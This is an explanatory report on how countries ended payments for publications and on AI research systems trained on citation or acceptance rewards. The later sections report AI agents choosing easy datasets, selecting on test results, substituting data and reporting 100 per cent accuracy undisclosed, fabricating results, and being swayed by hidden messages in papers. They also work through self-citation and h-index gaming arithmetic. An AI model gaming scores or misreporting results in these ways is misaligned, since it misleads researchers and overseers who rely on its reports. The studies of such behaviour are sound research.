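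In February 2020, China's science and education ministries issued two documents telling institutions to stop paying bonuses for papers and not to hire or promote anyone solely on the number of their papers or citations, according to Nature Index's *China bans cash rewards for publishing papers* (2020). Research-intensive universities had until 31 July to revise their rules, and institutions that kept rewarding indexed papers would lose funding for special projects. Researchers also had to publish at least a third of their papers in Chinese journals. The Scholarly Kitchen's *New Chinese Policy Could Reshape Global STM Publishing* (2020) notes that papers would remain a main indicator for basic research, an exception that covers many university scientists.

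Li Tang, who studies science policy at Fudan University, said the aim was to stop inappropriate publishing and citing, not to discourage papers in indexed journals. Futao Huang of Hiroshima University expected fewer poor or fraudulent papers, and thought China's total number of papers might fall too.

China's total output did not fall. Shu and colleagues counted a record 590,649 papers in Web of Science in 2020 and noticed no immediate change in how Chinese researchers published over the first 18 months. This was too early for a fair test, since many papers published in 2020 must have been submitted before the order. Over a longer period, *The Securitization of Science* (2026) reports that China's output in Scopus grew from about 604,000 publications in 2018 to 1.31 million in 2025. *Mapping retracted articles and exploring regional differences in China, 2012–2023* gives 1,073,392 for 2023.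 These figures imply growth of about 12 per cent a year up to 2023 and 10 or 11 per cent a year afterwards, which is at most a slight slowdown.

Quality is harder to judge. The citation impact of Chinese papers without foreign co-authors rose from 0.85 in 2018 to about 1.01 in 2025, where 1 is the world average. Researchers may have responded to the order by writing fewer but better papers than they otherwise would have. But Chinese researchers cite one another unusually often, so rapid growth in the number of Chinese papers could also have raised the figure.

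Retraction counts also cannot show whether misconduct became less common after the ban, because many retractions come years after publication and one publisher's investigation can dominate the count. Journals retracted between 253 and 325 papers by Chinese authors each year from 2012 to 2018, and 5,668 in 2023. *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies* cites a report that about 8,200 of some 9,600 papers retracted by the publisher Hindawi had an author in China. It also cites a survey, published in 2024, of trainee doctors at 17 hospitals in south-west China, in which 53.7 per cent admitted to some form of research misconduct. Misconduct clearly continued after the ban, but there is no similar survey from before 2020 to show whether it declined.

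### How the bonuses survived as points

The ban covered direct cash awards for individual papers. Some universities replaced them with points for each indexed paper, which they converted into salary at the end of the year. A university that used to pay $1,000 for a paper might now give it 10 points worth $100 each, so the author still earns $1,000. If the university instead divides a fixed sum among all the points, each paper earns less as colleagues publish more, but a researcher still gains by publishing. China's experience is therefore only partly a test of ending payments, because some universities kept paying for papers in another form.

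The ministries left the details of a replacement to the provinces. Of the 31 provincial governments, 16 issued their own documents, which repeated the ministries' principles but offered no alternative to indexed papers. The other 15 forwarded the ministries' documents. Meanwhile, the education ministry kept promoting Double First-Class, a programme that uses citation indicators to select universities for extra money. In Times Higher Education's *China’s promised research reform ‘little more than PR exercise’* (2022), Fei Shu added that senior officials had won promotion partly on paper counts and university rankings, so they had little reason to push for reform.

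The attempt to limit publication fees had no visible effect on the total either. Shu and colleagues estimated that Chinese institutions led 89,165 open-access papers in 2018, at a cost of about $165 million, and that between 58,769 and 83,961 of these would not have qualified for reimbursement under the new rules. Yet *Funding focus moving away from journal fees* (Li, 2026) reports that Chinese scholars published 313,500 papers with publication fees in 2024 and spent $909 million on them, over 20 per cent more than the year before. The two counts may differ in coverage, but that is unlikely to explain a more than threefold increase in papers.

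For projects funded since 2025, the National Natural Science Foundation of China requires at least 20 per cent of the papers that researchers list as representative to be in domestic journals, or one in a list of five. The science ministry's revised guidelines for national awards also call for a gradual increase in the share of papers in domestic journals. In March 2026 the Chinese Academy of Sciences stopped using academic funds and central government money to pay fees for 30 international journals, including *Nature Communications* and *Science Advances*. Tsinghua University now asks staff for up to five representative works, which can include books and patents.

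Evaluating researchers on five works removes most of the reward for a long list of papers, but requiring a minimum share of them to be in domestic journals changes where researchers publish without limiting how much. The requirement also guarantees Chinese journals a supply of papers, much as Kazakhstan's degree rules did for foreign journals, although researchers have less reason to present a weak paper as representative of their work. It may not reduce the number of international papers, because China is also launching English-language journals for authors worldwide.

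### Australia's removal of publications in 2017

The Australian government removed publications from the funding formula as part of a wider reform to encourage universities to work with business. Ian Watt, a former senior public servant, recommended the change in the Australian Department of Education and Training's *Review of Research Policy and Funding Arrangements* (2015). The government accepted the new formula in its *Turnbull Government response*. Under the official method, quoted in DDCA's *Student Completions And Research Income Drivers Of New Research Block Grant Arrangements* (2016), publication counts would no longer affect funding from 2017.

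Watt called publications a very important measure of academic productivity, but said that promotion and global university rankings gave academics far stronger reasons to publish than the payments did. Watt also said that publications were a poor measure of how well a university trained research students, but did not argue that the payments had damaged research. Under the old formula, publications would have determined A$132.0 million of the A$1,783.3 million in block grants for 2017, or 7.4 per cent. The new formula moved most of this money, along with other money that had depended on student numbers, towards universities with income from business and other users of research.

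In *Watt Review*, a written answer to a senator, the department predicted a "relatively small effect" and said it had not modelled how the change would affect different disciplines. No published study seems to have measured how the change affected Australian output or journal choice.

The delay between publication and payment complicates the timing of the change. Funding for 2016 depended on publications from 2013 and 2014, so papers from 2015 would first have counted in 2017. They earned nothing, although academics had written them under the old rules. The government also phased in the new formula for research training, basing part of each university's money on its previous allocation until 2021. Some universities therefore kept benefiting from old publications, but new publications no longer brought in more money.

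If Australian publishing did not change after 2017, that would support Watt's view of incentives at that time, but it would not show that Butler was wrong about the 1990s. The first global university rankings appeared only in 2003, so there were fewer other reasons to publish when the government introduced the formula.

### Denmark and Norway

Denmark's parliament closed the indicator under a political agreement in December 2021. Dalland (2023) explains in *Fastfrosset indikator* ("Frozen indicator") that universities kept receiving the money, divided according to the 2020 count, under an arrangement due to run until 2024. This makes Denmark a better test than a simple cut in funding would have been, because universities no longer earned anything for an additional paper, yet a later fall in output could not be explained by the loss of that money.

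The official reason for the closure was the cost of running the indicator. Jesper Schneider, who had advised the ministry when it chose the Danish model, doubted that this was the only reason and thought opponents had persuaded some politicians to drop it. He also said that such indicators often cause an initial shock that soon fades as people learn to pursue the indicator itself. If so, most of the motivating effect may have faded before 2021, leaving little for the closure to reverse.

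Some universities wanted their own indicator to replace the national one. *Development of New Research Indicator at Aalborg University* (Bennike and Melchiorsen, 2022) describes a committee set up to design one for the university's budget from 2024. Aalborg's board wanted the indicator to reflect differences between disciplines and to use responsible metrics, so it would not necessarily copy the national points system. But researchers there could still have reason to tailor their publishing to an indicator after the state had stopped using one.

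Nobody appears to have published a measurement of the closure's effect. A simple comparison of citations before and after would mislead, because Denmark's citation impact was already falling. *The scientific impact of Danish research 1980-2020* found that it had been falling since 2010. The decline began soon after the indicator was introduced, but several comparable countries had similar declines, so the indicator may not have caused it.

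Norway withdrew more gradually. The government announced the change in 2023, and publications from 2022 were the last to affect university funding, through the 2024 budget. According to *Spørsmål og svar om finansieringssystemet for universiteter og høyskoler* (2023), a Q&A from the education ministry (Kunnskapsdepartementet), the final payment used a three-year average so that a chance result in one year would not permanently change a university's grant. The average also reduced the reward for a last-minute rush to publish. As in Denmark, universities kept their existing grants.

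*Finansieringssystemet for universiteter og høyskoler* (Regjeringen, 2023) lists protecting universities' broad role in society among the Norwegian government's aims. The government kept payments for course credits and doctorates but dropped most of the others. According to RoRI, universities now report income from the European Commission and the Research Council of Norway only for statistics. Any change in publishing could therefore partly reflect the weaker incentive to win grants.

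In early figures, the University of Bergen (UiB, 2025) reported that publication output had fallen in the humanities, law and social sciences but risen in psychology. In the humanities, 38 per cent of publications in 2024 were at level 2, the more prestigious tier, which the university considered a good development. Removing the extra points for level 2 should, if anything, have lowered that share. One university's figures for one year can't show much, and Bergen asked whether staff were still recording their publications as completely as before.

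Payment can improve the reporting of publications, so ending it can make the records less complete. Schneider mentioned that Danish researchers no longer received emails reminding them to register their work. A fall in the number of publications in a national register might therefore mean only that researchers were reporting fewer of them. Web of Science and Scopus avoid this problem, but they miss much of the work published in Danish and Norwegian.

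### Why the behaviour can outlast the payment

A publication can earn a researcher a bonus, a promotion, a grant and a job offer from another university. Ending the bonus leaves the other rewards in place, and these may always have been larger, as tenure was for young Chinese researchers. China's order also told universities not to promote people solely on paper counts, but a committee could comply by considering something else alongside the count.

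No single government controls the international job market. A Norwegian doctoral graduate who hopes to work in Germany or the United States needs a publication record that hiring committees there will recognise, whatever Norway pays its universities. Li Tang doubted that China's international publishing would decline soon, partly because a growing number of Chinese researchers were educated or employed abroad. Tang also pointed out that researchers want colleagues in other countries to read their work, a motive unrelated to gaming.

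Rankings affect universities in a similar way. A university that stopped encouraging indexed papers while its rivals continued would probably fall in rankings that count them, and could then lose students and partners. Managers may therefore keep local targets after the national payment ends. Some behaviours are also hard to undo. A department that has spent a decade hiring people who publish quickly in English will still employ them after the rule changes.

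### What a reversal would look like

A better test of the effect of ending payments would track the specific behaviour each payment rewarded and compare people who lost the reward with people who kept it or never had it. Total output is not a good measure of that effect because it depends on too many other things.

| Country | Change to look for | Comparison group | First useful year of papers |
|---|---|---|---|
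| Australia | Smaller share of papers in the least-cited journals | Hospitals and government agencies, which the formula never covered | 2017 |
| China | Fewer papers in journals that attracted authors mainly through bonuses | Universities that ended bonuses before 2020 | 2021 |
| Denmark | Weaker preference for outlets that earned more points | Finland, which kept paying | 2023 |
| Norway | Smaller share of papers at level 2, and fewer added foreign addresses | Research institutes and hospitals, which kept the points | 2025 |

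The years allow about a year or more for work planned under the old rules to appear in print. Data for the first three countries already exist, so a wait for data no longer explains the lack of studies. Citations take longer to accumulate. A study that counts them in the year of publication and the following year could assess Norwegian papers from 2025 in 2027.

Some Chinese universities had stopped paying bonuses before the order, according to the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science, so they form a natural comparison group. But researchers would need each university's internal rules to know whether it had ended the payments or converted them into points. They would also need to cover Chinese-language journals, since a move to domestic outlets could appear in Scopus as a fall in output. *Beyond openness* (2025) uses a 2023 list of 1,987 core Chinese journals, which could serve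 as a fixed set. The effect of the 2025 grant rule will take longer to see, because many of the foundation's projects last three or four years and their final lists of papers will not arrive until about 2028.

Deutz and colleagues (2021) found that while Denmark's indicator was in force, natural scientists appeared to concentrate on high-impact journals that earned more points, social scientists published more journal articles, and humanities scholars contributed to more edited books. If the points caused these changes, the changes should weaken relative to Finland after the indicator ended.

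Norway offers the best comparison, because universities lost the payment while other institutions there kept it. The comparison is imperfect, since many doctors work for both a university and a hospital, and one paper can belong to both. Only the hospital can still earn points for being listed on a paper, so a rise in the share of these doctors who list only the hospital would suggest that the money had influenced which addresses they gave.

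## AI systems trained on citations and acceptance

Researchers have begun to train AI systems to propose work that attracts citations or wins acceptance. They use a bibliometric reward, meaning a score built from citations, publication counts or acceptance decisions. Training pushes an AI system towards whatever earns a high score, even though the system has no salary or career at stake. A flaw in the score can therefore distort the system's behaviour, much as a flaw in a funding formula distorts how a university behaves.

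Citations and acceptance can influence an AI research system in three ways. The system learns from published papers, which reflect their authors' citation habits. Developers can train it to score well on a second model that predicts citations or review scores. People can also select ideas or papers by whether they were actually accepted or cited. Even without a bibliometric reward, learning from published papers biases the system towards highly cited work.

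### Citation habits learned from the literature

Large language models learn by predicting the next words in large amounts of text, including scientific papers and their reference lists. *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias* (Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues, 2025) tested what OpenAI's GPT-4 had learned about citing. The researchers gave the model the introductions of 166 machine learning papers, without the reference lists, and asked it to suggest the missing references from memory. About 64 per cent of its suggestions were real papers, and their median citation count was 1,326 higher than that of the original references. The bias towards highly cited papers remained after the researchers adjusted for publication year, venue, title length and number of authors.

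Algaba, Holst and colleagues (2025), in *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?*, ran a similar test with a later model, GPT-4o, on 10,000 papers from many fields. About 90 per cent of the real papers the model suggested were among the most cited 10 per cent for their field and year. Over 60 per cent were in the top 1 per cent, more than twice the share among the papers' own references. But the model suggested fewer self-citations than the papers contained, even though the researchers had told it who the authors were.

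For *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had six models write replacement citation sentences for 1,746 papers on language processing. The models showed the same preference for popular papers, citing both popular and older papers more than the human authors did, and they criticised the cited work less. They also cited authors who were further from the paper's own authors in the co-authorship network, which is the opposite of what a citation club does.

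These biases can be explained without a reward. A famous paper appears in more reference lists, and so more often in a model's training text, which probably makes it easier for the model to recall. Only researchers whose papers are already famous benefit from the bias. But if researchers accept the model's suggestions, highly cited papers will gain even more citations, and citation counts will become weaker evidence of what researchers have found useful.

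*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, also describes the argument that because journals publish too many positive results, AI systems trained on the literature will propose hypotheses with the same bias. This is a prediction, whereas researchers have measured the citation bias directly.

### Training a model to predict citations

The most detailed example of a citation reward comes from Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*. They define scientific taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with potential for long-term impact, and measure impact by citations. They began with 2.1 million papers from the preprint server arXiv, published up to 2024, and paired papers from the same subcategory and a similar date. They kept a pair only if the citation counts differed enough:

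higher count − lower count ≥ 8, and (higher count − lower count) ÷ higher count ≥ 0.3

A paper with 20 citations could be paired with one that had 12, but a paper with 100 could not be paired with one that had 80, because that gap is only 20 per cent. This left 720,341 pairs, of which 83 per cent were in physics. Matching by field and date works roughly like the normalised scores that evaluators use, since neither paper benefits from being older or from being in a field that cites heavily. Topics within a subcategory can still differ in popularity.

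The researchers then trained a model called Scientific Judge by reinforcement learning, which has a model try many answers and makes the highest-scoring ones more likely. The model read the titles, abstracts and dates of both papers, wrote out its reasoning and chose one. It received a reward of 1 for choosing the more cited paper and 0 otherwise. The table shows the percentage of correct choices for the most accurate version.

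| What the model had to predict | Pairs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, papers from the training period | 1,000 | 69.7 | 82.7 |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 904 | 71.7 | 83.1 |
| Review scores at ICLR, a machine learning conference | 611 | 76.8 | 88.5 |
| Online attention | 599 | 78.1 | 86.3 |

None of the test papers in the first row appeared in the training data. An answer counted only if the model chose the same paper when the researchers reversed the order, so random guessing would score about 25 per cent. The much larger commercial model GPT-5.4 scored 81.6 on the first test. The citation tests were easier than the training pairs because the less cited paper in each test pair had at most half as many citations as the other.

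The model clearly learned something that applies to new papers. It also improved by 8 to 12 points on pairs linked to the same academic and on pairs with closely matched topics, so famous names and fashionable subjects are unlikely to explain all of its success. But predicting citations is different from judging research. In one published example, the model correctly chose a paper on a training algorithm, and its reasoning mentioned "citation momentum" and how long such algorithms stay relevant. These are good reasons to expect citations but have little to do with whether the work is sound. A title and abstract also don't show whether the researchers ran their experiments properly.

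### Rewarding ideas for predicted citations

Tong and colleagues next used a small version of Scientific Judge to train an idea generator, Scientific Thinker. For each of 4,000 highly cited papers from 2025, the generator proposed several follow-up ideas, each with a title and abstract. The judge compared every idea with every other:

reward = number of other ideas beaten ÷ number of other ideas

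An idea that beat three of four rivals earned a score of 0.75. After training, the larger generator's ideas beat those of its untrained version in 81.5 per cent of comparisons, and in 83.0 per cent when the starting papers came from later in 2025. Three other language models decided the winners by majority vote. Nobody carried out the ideas, and Tong and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluation may not reflect the ideas' real potential.

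In *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact* (2026), Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan objected that a judge trained on pairs with different research goals could learn superficial cues, such as how authors phrase results or how popular a topic is. They used a language model to extract a research goal and an idea from each of about 100,000 computer science papers, leaving out the results. They divided each paper's citations by its age and sorted the papers into five categories, from under about 0.3 citations a year to 40 or more. A four-year-old paper with 60 citations, or 15 a year, fell into the second-highest category. Unlike Tong and colleagues, they did not adjust for differences between subfields.

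Their reward model chose the right category 48.0 per cent of the time, compared with 27.7 per cent for GPT-5. They then trained a generator to propose ideas for a given goal, using a reward that rose from 0 to 5 as the predicted category rose. Fixing the goal stops the generator from raising its score by switching to a more popular subject. But each paper supplied only one idea for its goal, so the reward model could still have learned mostly which goals attract citations.

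Language models also judged the results of this study. They compared each generated idea with the original paper's idea, and by majority vote considered 51.7 per cent of the trained generator's ideas impactful, up from 30.7 per cent before training. The three judges' individual figures for the trained generator were 19.9, 50.6 and 81.8 per cent. All three preferred it to the untrained one, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

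One of the trained generator's published ideas, a method for detecting fake faces, included the claim that it achieved "state-of-the-art performance on two benchmark datasets". The generator had only written a description, and no experiments supported the claim. The untrained version's idea for the same goal included no such claim. A single example cannot show that the reward encourages invented results, and the published explanation for the idea's high rating mentions its technical detail rather than the claimed performance.

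Acceptance can also serve as the training signal. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, trained models to predict which of four tiers of journal had published an idea, given only a summary of its research question and theory. They rejected citations as a signal because citations build up over years and depend on the journal's prestige and the author's network. In management research, their best model was right 59.2 per cent of the time, compared with 41.6 per cent for a majority vote of journal editors and editorial board members and 25 per cent for random guessing.

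This test counts the journal's tier as the correct answer, so an expert who saw a real weakness in an idea published in a top journal lost a mark. Gong and colleagues accept that tier is only a proxy for quality. They used their models to evaluate ideas, not to train a generator, but training a generator on this score would create an incentive similar to that of Norway's journal levels.

### Automated reviewers and surface features

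Developers can also train a paper-writing system with predicted review scores. *CycleResearcher* (2024) describes an early example, in which a model trained on peer reviews reads a complete paper, simulates several reviewers and scores the paper from 1 to 10. That score becomes the writing system's reward. *ReviewRL* (2025) describes a reviewer model that receives more reward the closer its rating is to the average human score.

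Such a reward is only as good as the automated reviewer, and several studies have found that surface features affect the scores. *MMReview* (2025) reports that models tend to give longer papers higher scores, which does not match human judgements. *Style over Substance?* (2026) reports that changing a paper's wording can change the outcome of an automated review even when the research content stays the same.

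Automated reviewers may also favour text written by other language models. *LLM-REVal* (2025) compared human papers with matched papers written by a language model, and the automated reviewers gave the machine-written papers higher scores. For the 15 pairs with the largest gaps, human annotators preferred the human paper in 56.7 per cent of judgements and the machine-written one in 33.3 per cent. Those pairs were the most likely to contain errors, so the disagreement across all papers may be smaller.

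An author's identity can also affect how language models judge a paper. *Prestige over merit* (2025) cites an audit in which language models favoured economics papers by men, famous economists and authors at elite institutions. *Justice in Judgment* (2025), however, notes that bias towards prestigious institutions is weak or absent for some models.

A writing system trained against a reviewer with these biases could raise its score by writing longer papers in a favoured style. These studies measured the reviewers' biases but did not test whether a writing system would learn to exploit them. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, cite a report that researchers have already hidden messages in their papers to influence AI reviewers.

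### Selection by real acceptance and real citations

Developers have so far used real acceptance mainly to demonstrate what their systems can do. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) describes The AI Scientist, a system that writes complete machine learning papers. Its developers submitted three of these papers to a conference workshop, which accepted one. The system wrote the papers without human editing, but people chose which to submit. In one case they picked one idea out of 136 because it suited a dataset on crop pests. The acceptance therefore reflects human selection as well as the system's ability, and the system did not learn from it.

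Other developers compare systems by predicted acceptance. *FARS* (2026) describes a system that produces papers in large numbers. Its developers collected 282 expert reviews of 140 papers. They also used an automated reviewer to compare the system with its rivals by the share of papers scoring at least 6 out of 10, the reviewer's threshold for acceptance. If developers keep changes that raise this share, predicted acceptance becomes a bibliometric reward even if they never use it in training.

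Real citations arrive too slowly for most training, which needs thousands of scores quickly. Jiang (2026), in *HindSight*, avoided the wait by looking backwards. Jiang had a language model propose ideas using only literature from before June 2023, then searched 27,589 later papers for close matches. Each matching paper received an impact score:

impact = 0.6 × citations, scaled from 0 to 1 + 0.4 if a top conference published it

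An idea received the score of its highest-scoring match, or zero if it had none. If the highest-scoring match had half the maximum citations and appeared at a top conference, the idea would score 0.7.

Ideas from a system that could search the earlier literature averaged 0.297 on HindSight, compared with 0.119 for ideas proposed without searching. A language model's ratings of overall quality did not differ significantly between the two groups. Among the search-based ideas, those the model rated as more novel tended to score lower on HindSight, with a correlation of −0.29. Jiang concluded that language models overrate ideas that merely sound new, and suggested HindSight as an alternative target for optimisation.

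The same correlation could also be a reason not to train on HindSight. An original idea that nobody else pursued scores zero, however good it is. An idea in a crowded area has more chances to match a successful paper, because only the best match counts. Jiang acknowledges this bias towards conformity and considers it acceptable for measuring whether a system anticipates research trends. The bias would matter more if developers trained a system to maximise the score.

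### Shortcuts in automated research

Automated research systems already take shortcuts that make their results look better. Luo and colleagues tested two of them, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, on classifying sequences of coloured shapes, a task invented so that neither system could have encountered it before.

In the first test, the systems chose four of 20 datasets to evaluate a method on. When The AI Scientist v2 could see the best previous result for each dataset, 47.1 per cent of its choices came from the easiest of five groups, compared with 18.0 per cent when it could not. An easy dataset produces a high score but leaves less room to beat the previous record, so choosing one would mainly impress readers who look only at the score. Agent Laboratory showed no preference for easy datasets and took the first four on the list in 82.4 per cent of runs.

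Luo and colleagues also tested how the systems choose which experiment to report. Machine learning researchers are supposed to choose a method using training and validation data, and use separate test data only once, at the end, because selecting on test results inflates the performance a paper reports. Luo and colleagues gave each system five candidate experiments and then swapped the test results, so that the candidate with the worst training and validation results had the best test result. The AI Scientist v2 chose that candidate in 49.0 per cent of 200 trials, but had never chosen it before the swap. For Agent Laboratory, the share rose from 1 to 10 per cent.

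The researchers also gave the systems data in which they had deliberately mislabelled 20 or 30 per cent of the examples, so accuracy measured properly should not have been much above 80 or 70 per cent. In five of 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 used only part of the data or created its own, and in three of these it reported 100 per cent accuracy. Some of its papers did not disclose the substitution. However, neither system trained on the test data, and the researchers found no sign that either deliberately reported only the more flattering of two measures.

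Luo and colleagues trace the choice of experiments to each system's internal scoring, which had access to the test results. A bibliometric reward therefore did not cause these shortcuts, but the paper's last experiment is relevant to using acceptance as a reward. A language model given only the finished papers detected the flaws with 51.4 per cent accuracy, about the same as guessing, compared with 74.0 per cent when it was also given the code and logs. A reward based on the paper alone would therefore often fail to penalise such shortcuts.

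Other evaluations found more serious problems. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites a benchmark in which coding agents produced fabricated or invalid results in about 80 per cent of the cases inspected. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) tested three leading agents in 13 areas of computer science and also found fabricated results, though the main failing was weak experiments. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* reports that an automated reviewer that saw only the manuscripts rated the best agent's papers as equal to the average human submission to ICLR. Reviewers who also examined the code and data found the papers weaker than that rating suggested.

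Not every study has found such behaviour. In two case studies in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), researchers read all the code the agents had committed and the record of their model calls, and found no hidden or misrepresented results. The agents started with more marketable claims and dropped them in favour of negative results, although seven of 11 people had expected them to cherry-pick. Two cases are too few to estimate how often agents take shortcuts.

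### Formulaic papers from public health data

People can also direct AI tools to produce papers that add little. Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025), in *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, examined papers based on NHANES, a public survey of Americans' health and nutrition. They found many that followed one formula, linking a single factor to a single health condition even where several factors were likely to matter. They warned that paper mills could easily adopt this approach with AI tools.

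The formula can generate many false findings. Suppose a team tests 20 factors against 10 conditions, and no factor is related to any condition. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, about 10 of the 200 tests will appear significant. A team that reports all 200 tests in one paper can correct for this, but publishing the 10 significant results in separate papers hides the problem. Suchak and colleagues found that the formulaic approach avoided such corrections. Similar manuscripts have reportedly overwhelmed some journals, according to *More science friction for less science fiction* (Byrne and Stender, 2025).

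In these cases people chose the formula and submitted the papers, and the AI tools did not have to be trained on bibliometric rewards. Payments and promotion rules based on paper counts give authors a clear motive, but it is impossible to tell from the papers alone why anyone wrote them. It is also impossible to tell how many authors used AI, because ordinary statistical software can run the same analysis.

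### Isolating the effect of a citation reward

Tong and colleagues came closest to separating the effect of a citation reward from that of training in general. They trained a second version of their larger idea generator in the same way, but used the judge as it was before it learned to predict citations. This version won 73.0 per cent of comparisons with the untrained generator, while the version trained with the citation reward won 81.5 per cent. When the starting papers were from later in 2025, the figures were 70.5 and 83.0 per cent.

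An even match would be 50 per cent, so most of the first improvement did not depend on learning from citations. An ordinary language model's preferences were enough to produce it, perhaps partly because the models that judged the final ideas shared those preferences. Kale and colleagues did not train a comparable version, so their improvement could have come from any reward that favoured specific, detailed proposals.

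Neither study compared how often the different versions chose crowded topics or claimed results they did not have, so there is no direct evidence yet that a citation reward made an AI system game citations. Researchers could test this better by training two copies of the same system, one with a citation reward and one with another reward, then having scientists carry out a random sample of ideas from each. The comparison is essential because the systems that Luo and colleagues tested took shortcuts without a citation reward. If a system trained on citations took the same shortcuts, that would be evidence that the reward caused them only if they were more common than in the other copy.

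## Which of these patterns an AI research system would reproduce

There is no direct evidence of which patterns an AI research system would repeat, so any forecast has to rest on how such systems learn. The candidates from the national cases are publishing many papers in weak outlets, splitting one study into several papers, repeating one easy kind of output, self-citation, citation clubs, selective submission, and timing work to deadlines.

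### Four conditions

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies to AI a 1991 result by the economists Holmström and Milgrom, who proved that people with several tasks shift effort toward the ones that are easier to measure. The argument doesn't require dishonesty. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026), summarising earlier research, reports that the gap between a score and true quality widens as a system is trained harder to raise the score, regardless of intent.

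An AI system should therefore pick up a pattern when:

- the reward pays for it;
- the system can take the action;
- the action costs less than earning the same reward through better research;
- training gives feedback on it.

An AI system trained on scores needs feedback to learn a trick. Kale and colleagues had their generator propose four ideas for each research goal, and training favoured those that scored above the average of the four. The generator learned nothing about a trick if none of the four ideas used it or if it left the score unchanged.

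### Imitating the literature

A model trained only to imitate published papers reproduces whatever is common in them, including formulaic studies and papers that report only part of a larger project. Its training does not reward citations, and its operators decide how many papers to publish, where and when.

Such a model learns from many authors, so it mostly picks up what they share, which is the preference for famous work that Algaba and colleagues measured. It is less likely to copy self-citation, though the habit is common among human authors, because each author favours a different set of papers. AI systems may also cite fewer papers. The two papers that agents wrote in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* had 36 and 16 references, compared with 69 and 52 in the human papers on the same projects.

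### Training against a citation predictor

When Tong and colleagues used their predictor to score ideas, they gave it only the titles and abstracts of two papers and an instruction to assume that both appeared at the same time. Adding self-citations, choosing an easier journal or hurrying to meet a deadline would not have changed the score, so training could not have taught the generator to do any of them. Splitting a study across papers would probably have lowered the score, because the generator submitted one idea at a time and half a study looks less impressive than a whole one.

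The topic is visible, however. In one published example, the predictor correctly chose Google's report on its Gemini 2.5 models over a paper on extracting information from documents, partly because of Google's "brand power". A generator could exploit this by attaching its ideas to popular topics. The favoured topics may also depend on the scoring model. *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?* (2026) compared two models' scores for articles from 15 life science journals and found that one systematically scored virus research higher, while the other favoured machine learning and randomised trials.

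A predictor could also favour review articles, which summarise other people's research. *Artificial intelligence technologies to support research assessment* (2022) cites a study of 35 subjects in which reviews received 1.3 to 6.7 times as many citations as standard articles. *Bibliometric analysis of the world scientific production in Chemical Engineering during 2000-2011* (2020) reports that 650 of the field's 1,000 most cited papers from those years were reviews. Reviews suit a language model because they need no experiments. Developers can remove this incentive by excluding reviews from the data. Kale and colleagues dropped about 32,000 reviews and surveys, though mainly because such papers rarely contain a new idea to extract.

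The bias isn't inevitable even without this step. In another of Tong and colleagues' examples, their larger predictor compared a new benchmark with an overview of a popular image-recognition system. It wrongly predicted that the benchmark would get more citations, on the grounds that reviews typically get fewer.

Predictors may reward claimed results too. *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* (2025) found that citation predictions were more accurate when the text included results than when it gave only a hypothesis. A generator scored on abstracts could raise its score by describing successful experiments that nobody has run. But Tong and colleagues' generator did this before training, so it can happen without a citation reward.

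More accurate citation predictors could create more opportunities for gaming. *PreScience* (2026) improved its citation forecasts by adding a paper's influential references and its authors' earlier work, and improved them slightly more by adding data such as the authors' h-index. When a predictor uses references as input, a system that generates papers can raise its score by changing the references. The system would learn to cite itself only if the predictor associated self-citation with later citations.

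### Rewards from real publications and citations

If a system is rewarded for papers that it actually publishes, producing more papers and splitting studies will tend to increase a reward based on the total, but usually not one based on the average per submission. Suppose a complete study has a 60 per cent chance of acceptance, and each half, submitted separately, has a 40 per cent chance. Splitting the study raises the expected number of accepted papers from 0.6 to 0.8, but lowers the expected acceptance rate from 60 to 40 per cent.

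Splitting one study into several papers may still be rarer among AI systems than among people. Researchers do this because results take a long time to produce. One version of The AI Scientist wrote papers for about $10 to $15 each, according to *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, and a system that can produce another weak paper at that price has little need to divide a good one. A $500 fee at a weak journal would be more than 30 times the cost of writing the paper, so a system with a limited budget would do better with free outlets, such as preprint servers and some workshops, if papers there count toward its reward.

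A system can meet the conditions more often by repeating one easy product. Training strengthens whatever has worked, so a template that reliably wins acceptance should displace riskier work, much as short reports of crystal structures did for Gao at Heilongjiang University. This could also happen with a predictor. Tong and colleagues compared each idea only with other ideas for the same starting paper, so a formula that won once could win again with every new one.

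Selective submission becomes easier when drafts are cheap. If each weak paper has an independent 5 per cent chance of acceptance, the chance of at least one acceptance is 64 per cent with 20 papers and 95 per cent with 60. At $15 each, 60 papers cost $900. A system that can score its own drafts and submit only the best would need fewer submissions.

*Academic Conferences are Potentially Facing Denominator Gaming* (2026) warns that automated agents make it feasible to generate thousands of plausible papers. If a conference always accepts a quarter of its submissions, adding 400 papers that are sure to be rejected creates 100 more places for the other submissions. Whoever sent the 400 could benefit if they had also submitted other papers.

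An AI research system is least likely to reproduce the timing of work to deadlines. British researchers had to publish a paper by a set date for it to count, and most AI training has no such deadline. Developers could create one by accident, for instance by counting all citations received by a fixed date, which would reward early publication.

### The arithmetic of self-citation

Suppose a system publishes N papers and each cites all its predecessors. The second paper makes one citation, the third makes two, and the last makes N − 1:

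total citations = 1 + 2 + … + (N − 1) = N(N − 1)/2

If a system writes N papers and each one cites all the earlier ones, the k-th paper receives N − k citations. The h-index is the largest k for which N − k is at least k, which is N/2, rounded down. With 100 papers, the system would have 4,950 citations and an h-index of 50 without a citation from anyone else.

An editor would probably notice a paper with 99 self-citations. But even if each paper were limited to ten, the system could still reach an h-index of 30 by choosing carefully which papers to cite. That requires 900 citations (30 papers cited 30 times each), and the 100 papers could supply 945.

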